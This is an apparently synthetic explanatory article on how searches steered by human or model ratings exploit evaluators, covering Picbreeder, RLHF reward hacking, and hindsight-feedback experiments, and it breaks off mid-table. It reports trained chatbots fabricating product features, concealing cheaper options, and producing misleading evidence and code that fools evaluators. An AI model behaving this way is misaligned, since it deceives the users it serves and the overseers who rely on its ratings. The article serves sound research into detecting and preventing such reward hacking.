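# Safeguards against evaluator exploitation in human-steered generative search

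## How a search steered by people comes to exploit their judgment

In human-steered generative search, a program generates a batch of pictures, designs, answers or ideas, and people choose among them or rate them. The program then keeps, varies or learns from the ones they favored before it generates again. Engineers use this method when they cannot write down what they want. Nobody has a formula for an attractive image or a helpful answer, but most people can recognize one quickly. An evaluator is a person who judges the candidates, or a model that stands in for a person.

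A search steered by people keeps what they approve, including candidates that merely look good to them. People often judge in haste, and length, polish, formatting or vivid color can sway them regardless of substance. Researchers have tried several safeguards: showing evaluators how a piece of advice turned out before they rate it, correcting scores for length, forcing variety into the candidates, spreading the judging over many people, giving evaluators a list of possible flaws, and consulting experts whose judgments don't steer the search. Any of these may have drawbacks, since a filter strict enough to stop empty candidates can also stop new ones.

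### Breeding pictures and training chatbots

The oldest form of the method is interactive evolution, which goes back to a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a modern version, which uses a neural network trained to turn a list of 20 numbers into a picture, say of a shoe. The program generates 20 random lists and shows the user the resulting pictures. The user doesn't handle the numbers, but only clicks on the pictures with a trait worth keeping. The program keeps the lists for those pictures, makes new ones by mixing the numbers of two chosen lists and adding random noise, and includes two new random lists to keep introducing unfamiliar traits. It then shows the next generation of pictures. In a test with 16 volunteers, many could recreate a target shoe within a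 few generations, but with faces they usually matched only a few characteristics.

People who steer a search get tired, which the field calls user fatigue, and this stops many searches before they reach anything notable. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) cite a survey that put a normal session at 10 to 20 generations for one person, or 150 to 300 images at 15 images a generation. Two ways to get around this limit are to let people continue each other's work, as the website Picbreeder did, and to train a model to predict people's verdicts and use its predictions to steer the search.

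Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method of fitting language models to people's preferences, takes the route of prediction. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give the preferred kind of answer a higher number. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high numbers, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write the goal as maximizing

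E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward model's number, and KL a measure of how far the trained model π has moved from the original π_ref. The constant β sets the price of moving. Nobody clicks through generations here, but the loop is the same, and a reward model does not get tired. The search can put far more candidates to it than any person would look at, including strange ones unlike anything in the comparisons it learned from.

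### Exploitation, error, taste and deceit

From here on, evaluator exploitation means that a search raises its score through weaknesses in the evaluator's judgment, without a matching gain in quality or novelty. Machine-learning researchers mostly call it reward hacking. It requires no intent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a process that retains high-scoring outputs will concentrate on the evaluator's mistakes, even if nothing in the process represents them. In Wahi's example, from a production system, a program repeatedly revised the instructions of a language model that looked for defects and explained its findings. One revision raised the share of explanations that satisfied a model judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions had picked up vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system identified defects no more precisely than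 before.

Averaging over enough verdicts removes most of the damage from random errors, such as misreadings and misclicks, because they vary from one verdict to the next and from one evaluator to another. Inconsistent verdicts may even help by encouraging a search to explore, according to *Collaborative Neuroevolution Overview*, a set of university course slides. The errors that matter for exploitation are the ones evaluators share, which averaging does not remove. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people who graded language models' answers over several rounds, found that fluent and natural wording influenced the verdicts more than factual accuracy did. The evaluators skimmed for keywords and had trouble spotting contradictions. Some shared errors are harmless, however. Wahi observes that if an evaluator adds the same constant to every score, the ranking does not change and the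 search is unaffected.

Differences of taste are harder to separate from exploitation, because two people who prefer different pictures need not be mistaken about anything. A workable test is whether the evaluator would stand by the verdict after learning more. Someone who likes a garish picture, and still likes it a month later with full knowledge of how it came about, simply has a taste for garish color. But a reader who approved an argument because of an impressive quotation, and withdraws the approval on learning that nobody ever said it, was exploited. The test matters more for advice, research proposals and computer code, which have consequences that a first look does not reveal, than for decorative images, which are mostly meant to look attractive.

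Deliberate deception requires knowing that a claim is false, but a search can arrive at fabricated statistics merely because earlier answers containing statistics scored well. A safeguard that looks for signs of intent can therefore miss this kind of exploitation.

### A score made of quality and appeal

We can estimate the damage with a simple model. Each candidate has a quality q and an appeal a, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Their standard deviations are 1 and σ, respectively. The evaluator's score is q + a. The search generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

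The score has standard deviation √(1+σ²), and the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51·√(1+σ²). Quality and appeal are independent normal variables, so they contribute to this expected score in proportion to their variances. Quality accounts for 1/(1+σ²) of it, and appeal for the rest. The winner's expected quality is therefore 2.51/√(1+σ²).

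| σ (spread of appeal) | Winner's score | Of which quality | Of which appeal | Appeal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 20% |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 80% |

At σ = 2, the winner has the highest score of any winner in the table but the lowest quality. An evaluator who saw only quality would do slightly better choosing from five candidates (1.16 on average) than this one does choosing from a hundred. Increasing the search to 10,000 candidates at σ = 2 raises the winning score from 5.61 to 8.61, but raises quality only from 1.12 to 1.72.

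The arithmetic so far would be the same if a were a momentary slip by the evaluator, but a slip does not carry over to the next round, whereas a candidate's offspring inherit its appeal. Suppose each child differs from its parent by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1 in quality and 0.3 in appeal, and the evaluator keeps the best-scoring of 15 children in every generation. Each round then adds about 0.05 to quality and 0.49 to appeal. After 20 rounds, quality has risen by 1.1 and appeal by 9.9. Appeal varied three times as much as quality but grew nine times as fast, because the gains are proportional to the variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations.

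Raising a result's appeal usually seems easier for a search than raising its quality. Wang and colleagues list wordiness, deferential formatting and high-contrast image artifacts as traits that survive when human preferences are reduced to a single number. These traits are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training drifts toward them.

In the cases above, quality at least went up. It need not. Let appeal and quality have a correlation ρ, negative when candidates buy their charm at the expense of substance. The winner's expected quality becomes

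2.51 · (1 + ρσ) / √(1 + 2ρσ + σ²).

With σ = 2 and ρ = −0.5 this is zero, so the winner of 100 candidates is on average no better than one picked at random. If the correlation is more negative, the winner is on average worse than a random pick, and a larger search makes it worse still. Which case applies depends on the search. Wahi cites work on picking the best of n outputs in which, depending on the conditions, true quality improves steadily as n grows, peaks and then falls, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers.

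### What happened to human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence from real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known right answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the first, the language model picked one of two answers to a question from the QuALITY dataset and argued for it. Each question was about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The second task used programming problems from the APPS dataset, and a program counted as correct if it passed every supplied test (34 on average).

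For the questions, the study trained against two reward models, one built from human judgments of arguments and one from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. For the programs, it rewarded passing the two simplest tests. This reward was close to how people judged programs. In a pilot study, evaluators checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, and the reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

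Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Each group judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions, without knowing which was which. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Setup | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
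|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The wrong answers had become harder to catch. People were no less diligent, since they used their full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Before training, the model often fabricated nonsensical evidence, or began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. Afterwards, its fabricated evidence was more convincing and its arguments were coherent. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on their own tests, which the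 programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, against 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but only the trained model's program passed all the evaluators' tests.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their remaining errors misled people far less, so the reward was the problem. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

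Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models never saw the story that the questions were about. The language model saw only the opening, cut so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions had no determinable answer. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward only what sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the Chatbot Arena setup with full stories, a newer language model and room for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since real evaluators cannot check long documents either, but their paper had not mentioned this design choice.

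The critique has its own limits, since Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell to near chance and the reward hacking still did not return, so missing text alone does not account for the original result. They do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that this has happened in products trained on their users' own feedback; OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is one example. The 2024 experiment can no longer support the claim that ordinary, competently run RLHF has effects of this size, but it remains good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained the way its model was. Together, the two experiments fit the q + a model rather well, since the search raised appeal when the training setup put quality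 out of reach and raised quality once it was within reach and the reward could register it.

Other experiments point the same way as the original. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses earned the top rating, an increase of 48%, but empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements) all became more common on a benchmark of marketplace conversations. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained a model to write product descriptions that pleased a simulated audience, then showed them to real people, who preferred them to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. These people judged only which description made a purchase more likely, so the test did not measure accuracy. It does show that training a model to please simulated evaluators can also make its writing somewhat more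 appealing to human ones.

### Stepping stones

The obvious defense is a stricter evaluator who rejects every candidate without clear value. This may be sound policy for questions with known answers, but it causes a problem when people want something new. Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist then at the University of Central Florida, came across this problem by accident in 2007 on Picbreeder, a website he had built with his students.

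Picbreeder shows 15 images made by small networks of mathematical functions; the user picks one or more, and 15 variations appear. Stanley found an image that resembled an alien's face and began breeding it to get more alien faces. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019), the round eyes happened to move lower until they resembled wheels, and he went on to breed a sports car. If he had wanted a car from the start, he would have thrown the face away. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley adds that he would not have bred the face himself; another user had done that. The face was a stepping stone, a candidate that can later lead to a valuable one, whatever its own worth. When Stanley traced the ancestry of other striking images on the site, he found that nearly all descended from images that looked completely different.

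Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested the idea behind the car anecdote experimentally in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They took six images that people had already bred on Picbreeder and set each as a target for the same algorithm with the same kind of network. A formula replaced human choice, scoring each candidate by how closely its brightness matched the target's, both point by point and in the changes between neighboring points. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation. Fourteen runs succeeded for the simplest image, 11 for a crescent and just one for an eye, at generation 4,840, where the original user had needed 12 generations. No run succeeded for the other three, a warped pattern, a butterfly and a skull. People had reached the skull in 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images,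 while a full run went through 4.5 million. Even the successful runs gave poor results, since the networks they produced for the simplest image and the crescent were two to four times as large as the originals.

Woolley and Stanley tested whether a bad formula was to blame by supplying the right network structure for the simplest image and evolving only its connection strengths. Nineteen of 20 runs then succeeded, which suggests the formula was not at fault. They argue that a better formula would do more harm. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and the more accurately a formula measures likeness to a skull, the lower it scores a donut.

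The comparison involves some hindsight, because nobody had asked Picbreeder's users for a skull. They found one among thousands of images, and Woolley and Stanley concede that a person who set out to breed it again from scratch would almost certainly fail too. Later work has also narrowed the result. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the task with quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of the best overall, and matched the user-bred images far better than a search for likeness alone. According to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), direct mathematical optimization of a network whose structure is fixed in advance also works well. A search can therefore reach these images as targets, but evolution that keeps only the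 candidates most like the goal fails.

Keeping only the best-liked candidates would have lost good images on Picbreeder as well. Secretan and colleagues found that top-rated images had more top-rated offspring than others did (0.37 on average, against 0.09 for all images), yet most top-rated images did not have a top-rated parent. A stepping stone may have a low q in the score q + a, since its value lies in the quality of descendants that do not exist yet, which the score does not include. The users who kept the donut and the dish did so because they liked how they looked. A search can exploit that response to appearance, but here it preserved the path to the skull, so a safeguard that removes appeal from the verdict could close such paths.

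Rewarding difference for its own sake does not stop a search from exploiting its evaluators. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) credits Picbreeder's success to its many users with their many different preferences, which gave an advantage to anything interestingly different and so preserved potential stepping stones. Interesting differences are hard to reward because in most domains candidates can also differ in endless ways that lead nowhere, and a search rewarded for difference will find the ones that are easiest to produce. The result is apparent novelty, which looks new to an evaluator at first sight, whereas real novelty is still new and worth having after someone has examined its sources, workings or consequences. An evaluator who sees only the current candidate, perhaps the three-hundredth of the session, will have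 trouble telling the two apart.

A safeguard can make verdicts more accurate but stop the search from finding anything new, or it can keep the search exploring but let exploits through. In every case, evaluating a safeguard means checking both whether it brought judged success closer to real success and whether the search still produced real novelty.

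## Rating advice after its outcome is known: the hindsight feedback experiments

A shopper who rates a sales chatbot at the end of the chat has not yet used the television they bought. The rating depends partly on a guess about how the purchase will turn out, and that guess rests largely on what the chatbot said. A search that learns from such ratings can raise them either by improving the advice or by raising the shopper's expectations.

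The obvious remedy is to ask evaluators for feedback after they know the consequences of an answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), compared chatbots trained on this hindsight feedback with chatbots trained on foresight feedback, which evaluators give beforehand. Letting people suffer the results of bad advice just to collect their ratings would be slow and sometimes unethical, so during training a language model played the customers and the purchases were imaginary. Real people took part only in testing the finished chatbots.

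### The prediction inside a rating

Let m be the chatbot's message, d the decision the user makes after reading it, o the outcome, and u(d, o) what that outcome is worth to the user. In simplified form, the two values are

foresight value: F(m) = E[u(d, o)], with o drawn from B(o | d, m)

hindsight value: H(m) = E[u(d, o)], with o drawn from W(o | d).

B is the user's belief, after reading m, about what will happen. W is the world, or a model of it, and does not take m as an input. The message still affects H through the decision d, as advice should, but it cannot change the outcome of a given decision.

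Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. Buying a set with 8K is worth 1, buying one without it −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot claims that one of the sets has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure the claim is true, the foresight value F is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0, so immediate ratings favor the false answer. In hindsight, the false answer is worth −1 and the honest one is still worth 0, so hindsight ratings favor the honest answer. In the earlier score q + a, the hindsight value H corresponds to the quality of the advice, q, and F − H to its appeal, a.

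The full definitions add up rewards over many time steps and discount the later ones, but Liang and colleagues prove that an evaluator only has to wait a limited time. If each step multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, and R is the gap between the worst and best rewards, then judging after N steps misstates the difference between two chatbots by at most γ^(N+1)·R/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and R = 2, the bound is 18 for an immediate rating, which is too large to be useful, and 0.09 after 50 steps. The proof assumes that evaluators correctly assess everything that has happened up to the time of rating. The bound covers only the error from stopping early, not errors in a simulated outcome.

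### A shop with three options

In each scenario a customer visits an online shop that offers three versions of a product, such as a television or a dishwasher. Each version has eight features, and the shop's records list each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot's instructions include these records. The customer sees at most the prices, has one feature that the product must have, and in some scenarios also wants to pay as little as possible. A fixed rule gives the customer's true utility:

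| Result of the visit | Utility |
|---|---|
| No purchase | 0 |
| The item lacks the required feature | −1 |
| The item has the feature, and price does not matter | 1 |
| The item has the feature, and price matters | price of the cheapest item with the feature ÷ price paid |

A customer who pays $950 for a suitable dishwasher when another suitable one costs $770 gets 770/950, or 0.81.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, simulated the customers. It talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the advice. With immediate feedback, it gave its rating right after the conversation. With partial hindsight, it was first told whether the item it had bought met the requirement, and with oracle hindsight, it was first given the full information.

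To check this stand-in, Liang and colleagues had 30 people in each of ten scenarios talk to the chatbots of two rival stores and pick the store they preferred. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but a stand-in that agreed with the majority only three times in four would also match all ten about once in 18 attempts. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that models can replace users in general. It has a model revise answers with and without a user's actual feedback, and argues that this feedback carries information that models cannot detect.

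The study trained two smaller Meta models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as the chatbots, using two methods. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reward model scores new answers the chatbot generates during training, as in the RLHF recipe described earlier. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed set of answer pairs instead of a reward model, and makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

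### Satisfaction rose while utility fell

With immediate feedback, the simulated customers grew steadily more satisfied as training went on, while their true utility dropped below zero. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together. These are the final figures for Llama-2-7b, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
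| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these highly satisfied customers bought an item without the required feature, since only such items score below zero. PPO did more damage than DPO, as one would expect if the harm comes from searching, because PPO keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. The hindsight figure of 0.18 is better than it looks, because in some scenarios no item has the feature and the best possible result is 0, so even a perfect chatbot would average less than 1.

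In one example, none of the shop's three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two of them did, and the customer bought the cheaper of the two for $1,021. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that none of them did, and the customer left without buying.

*Machine Bullshit*, by largely the same research group, measured how often this happens. Before training on immediate satisfaction, Llama-3-8b claimed that a product had the desired feature in 11.8% of cases where its instructions indicated that the feature was absent, and in 20.9% of cases where they didn't indicate either way. After training, the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%. The model's internal estimates of what was true had degraded much less than its statements, so the main effect of training was to make the statements depend less on those estimates. The study examined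 the chatbots that Liang and colleagues had already trained, so it adds evidence about their behavior but does not independently replicate the training.

The shop experiment avoids the main fault that Chandna and colleagues found in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the language model often lacked the text it needed to answer correctly. In the shop, the chatbot's instructions contained the facts, so it could always answer honestly, but the customer did not have them. A customer who rates the advice immediately cannot check any of the features, so the rating cannot depend on whether the chatbot told the truth. This makes the shop close to a worst case for ordinary feedback, and a shopper who can look up the specifications should be harder to fool. The size of the effect is therefore specific to this setup, but its direction probably carries over to other advice that people cannot check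 immediately.

The published version of *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the experiments from televisions to restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, with similar results. The shopping chatbots were also given general tests of truthfulness unrelated to shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which asks a model to tell whether an answer contains made-up content, Llama-3-8b scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight training. Training the model to please customers therefore made it somewhat less accurate outside shopping, while hindsight training mostly preserved its existing ability.

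### Two hundred shoppers

The human study used 200 people recruited online and two versions of Llama-3-8b, both trained with DPO, one with immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues drew ten scenarios at random from a test set of 1,200 and assigned ten people per scenario to each chatbot. Participants were given a requirement, asked the chatbot about the feature or the price, got answers it had generated in advance, and then bought something or left. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which was the measure of regret.

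| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most for a search steered by people. One chatbot left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing, and the other clearly helped its users. Their immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 points, about a third of the standard error of that difference, so a search that learned from those ratings would have had no basis for favoring the helpful chatbot. Ratings given after the outcome was known differed by 1.06 points, between five and six standard errors.

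Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005), but not among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). This fits the definitions above. When the chatbot tells the truth, the user's belief B is close to the world W, so a foresight rating is close to a hindsight rating. The rate of made-up statements across the ten scenarios was 80% for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and zero for the hindsight-trained one.

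The comparison is fair, with random assignment and people who had played no part in the training. However, the result is narrower than its p-values suggest (around 10⁻⁸ for both the later ratings and utility). The p-values were calculated as if the 200 participants were independent, but the participants read prepared answers about only ten shopping trips, so the evidence that the result holds for other products comes from ten cases. Participants also spent no money and did not need a dishwasher. The median session took 4 minutes 54 seconds, so they rated the advice "after the outcome" only a few minutes later, when the screen displayed a fact about the product. The study shows that people revise their ratings when they learn such a fact, but not how they would feel after a year with the dishwasher.

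### How accurate a simulation has to be

Liang and colleagues also claim that simulated outcomes are good enough even when the simulator is poor. They tested this by replacing the large model in the simulation with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, which simulates outcomes less accurately. With PPO, most of the benefit remained. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large model and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

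A short calculation shows why this can work. In the example of the shop without an 8K television, suppose the simulator reports the wrong resolution in a share ε of cases, regardless of what the chatbot said. A false claim that sells a television then scores −(1 − ε) + ε = 2ε − 1 on average. If the simulator is wrong 30% of the time, this is −0.4, still worse than the 0 for an honest answer. Such errors weaken the signal, but an honest answer scores higher on average as long as the simulator is wrong less than half the time.

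The simulator's errors may also depend on the chatbot's message. Suppose the simulator takes the whole conversation as input and, in a share δ of cases, repeats the chatbot's claim as if it were the outcome. The formula is still 2δ − 1, but the wording of the claim now affects δ, and training will favor any wording that increases it. Once δ exceeds one half, training rewards the false claim again. The chatbot can then mislead the simulator as it could a human rater, which makes the "hindsight" rating a foresight rating in effect. Hindsight feedback therefore most needs a simulator whose errors do not depend on what the chatbot wrote.

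The shopping experiment had an unusual degree of this independence. Liang and colleagues write that the system supplied ground-truth information about the outcome after the customer had decided. A weak simulator could misjudge how a customer chooses or how pleased a customer would be, but it did not have to guess whether the television had 8K, because that was in the shop's records. Liang and colleagues state in the 2026 version that their theoretical result holds even for outcomes drawn from the AI's own world model. The shopping experiment supports this for cases where the decisive facts are on record. For advice about a career, a diet or a research project, the simulator would have to generate those facts too, and a misconception that led a model to give bad advice would probably also lead it to predict that the advice works.

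Independence can fail in other ways too. A coding system may write both a program and the tests meant to reveal its faults. Even real outcomes can depend on the message, since a guest who has heard that a wine is superb may enjoy it more. A simulator may also change over time. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF*, study reward models that developers retrain on the output of the system those models steer. They show mathematically that the system then influences the future reward model as well as the current score, and that the standard method ignores this influence and can fail badly as a result. They do not discuss simulated outcomes, but a simulator that learned from the search's own output would be open to the same influence.

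### Outcomes that nobody sees

Liang and colleagues report a failure that shows hindsight covers only what the evaluator sees. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them and cost $950, option B had them and cost $770, and it was unclear from the records whether option C had them. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only A met the requirement, so the customer bought it. In hindsight, the customer would see that the racks were adjustable but would not learn that B was available for less. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal or misstate prices.

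Oracle hindsight would expose the trick, and it is easy to provide in the shop because the records cover all three products. Outside the shop, people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and they learn least about the candidates they reject. A participant who left the shop without buying learned nothing new before the second rating, so if a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, that rating could not have reflected it.

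The study did not measure novelty. Its utility rule counts the required feature and the price, and every item was in the shop from the beginning, so there was nothing new to find. Hindsight feedback reduced exploitation in this task, but we don't know whether it would help or hinder a search for new things. It could help, since an idea that only looks original should get lower ratings once people have tried it. But it can't help a strange idea that everyone rejects at first sight, because there is no outcome to rate unless somebody tries the idea anyway.

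A simulator can produce an outcome for any candidate, including those that nobody would try, but its predictions come from records of things that already exist. This hardly matters in the shop, where eight features with three possible entries each give 6,561 versions of a product, all combinations of familiar parts. A generative search, however, is supposed to produce designs outside such a fixed set. For an unfamiliar design, a simulator has to extrapolate from the most similar designs in its records, and it can be wrong in either direction. It may predict failure because similar designs failed before, so that the search drops something new and good. Or it may predict success for a design with a flaw that no earlier one had.

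A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates discards those the simulator underrates and accumulates those it overrates, so the simulator's error takes the place of appeal in q + a. If the error is larger for unfamiliar candidates, as seems likely, unfamiliar winners will fall short of their scores most often. One could use the simulator more cautiously, to find candidates whose outcomes are uncertain and worth testing in a real trial, rather than to replace the trial.

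Stepping stones are a further problem because their benefits may come very late. The theorem about limited waiting depends on giving late rewards little weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives after 70 steps counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. That may be reasonable for a dishwasher, but a search that applied the same discount to Picbreeder's donut would have given it almost no credit for the skull that later came from it.

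### Waiting for real consequences

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses real reactions instead of simulated ones, training on the messages that users send after an answer. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets something else, and complains. The method gives the same model the original question together with the complaint, checks which words of the old answer become less probable, and trains the model to make those words less likely. This is hindsight in a limited sense, since the user has seen the answer but usually has not acted on it yet. The method should work well for ignored instructions and other faults that are visible at once, but the shopper who wrongly believes that the television has 8K sees nothing to complain about and may even send a message of thanks.

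In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) waited longer before asking for a second rating. They built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it ends, and again when they open an email that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks. Of 182 recorded conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

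Trust fell by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and 32 of the 40 changes in trust were downward. Accuracy ratings fell 20 times and rose three times. One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force. Another raised an answer's accuracy rating after reading several papers on the subject. Satisfaction also fell in the shopping study, by a much larger 1.09 points among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The difference is not surprising, since every buyer in that study learned explicitly whether the chatbot's recommendation had worked out, whereas an email is only a sign that something related may have happened.

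The evidence is limited, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge. Trust was the only one of five rated qualities to change significantly (p = 0.045), and even if none had really changed, five independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 more than a fifth of the time. The study had no comparison group that simply rated the same answers twice, so some of the decline may come from second thoughts unrelated to consequences. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations, and a grade can easily take longer than 44 hours to arrive. The study also did not train a model on the later ratings. It therefore supports the premise of hindsight feedback, that verdicts change after use, but does not test whether real delayed verdicts make a better chatbot.

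Waiting for outcomes also slows a search, and the delay recurs in every generation. At 44 hours per round, the 74 generations that led to Picbreeder's skull would take about four and a half months. Carrying out a research idea takes longer than using a travel tip, so a search for research ideas could use real hindsight for only a few of its candidates.

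## Research ideas scored before and after they were carried out

Two studies at Stanford University had experts rate research ideas before and after someone carried them out. In the first, experts rated written proposals, some by other experts and some by a language model. In the second, researchers carried out 43 of these proposals, spending about 100 hours on each, and a new panel rated the results. Comparing the two sets of ratings shows how well experts can judge an idea by reading it, and whether they overrate a model's ideas more than people's.

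### Ratings on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 natural language processing researchers $300 each to write one proposal, with $1,000 bonuses for the five that reviewers rated highest. Every proposal had to describe a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as coding, mathematics or social bias. For each human proposal, a program built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated one on the same topic. Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from, spending about half an hour on each review.

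For each topic, the program looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and threw out those too similar to earlier ones, which left only about 200. The same language model then ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs over five rounds, and the study used the top-ranked ones. Chenglei Si also made a separate selection by hand from the same pool.

| Average score (1–10) | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas, ranked by the model | Model's ideas, picked by Si |
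|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the study treated reviews, ideas or reviewers as the independent cases. However, the researchers it was compared with did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea only after joining the study, and on average the group ranked their submissions in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

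The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half and compared their verdicts on the ideas that one half ranked in the top or bottom quarter. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 71.9% for reviewers of complete papers at a large machine-learning conference. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10). A proposal could therefore score well by sounding new, even if reviewers doubted it could be carried out.

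### A hundred hours of work per idea

For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 66 researchers. Each named preferred topics and received a randomly chosen proposal on one of them. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Of the 43 who finished, 24 used the model's ideas and 19 used experts' ideas. Then 58 experts, again without knowing the source of each idea, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

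| Average score (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before → after | Change | Model's ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
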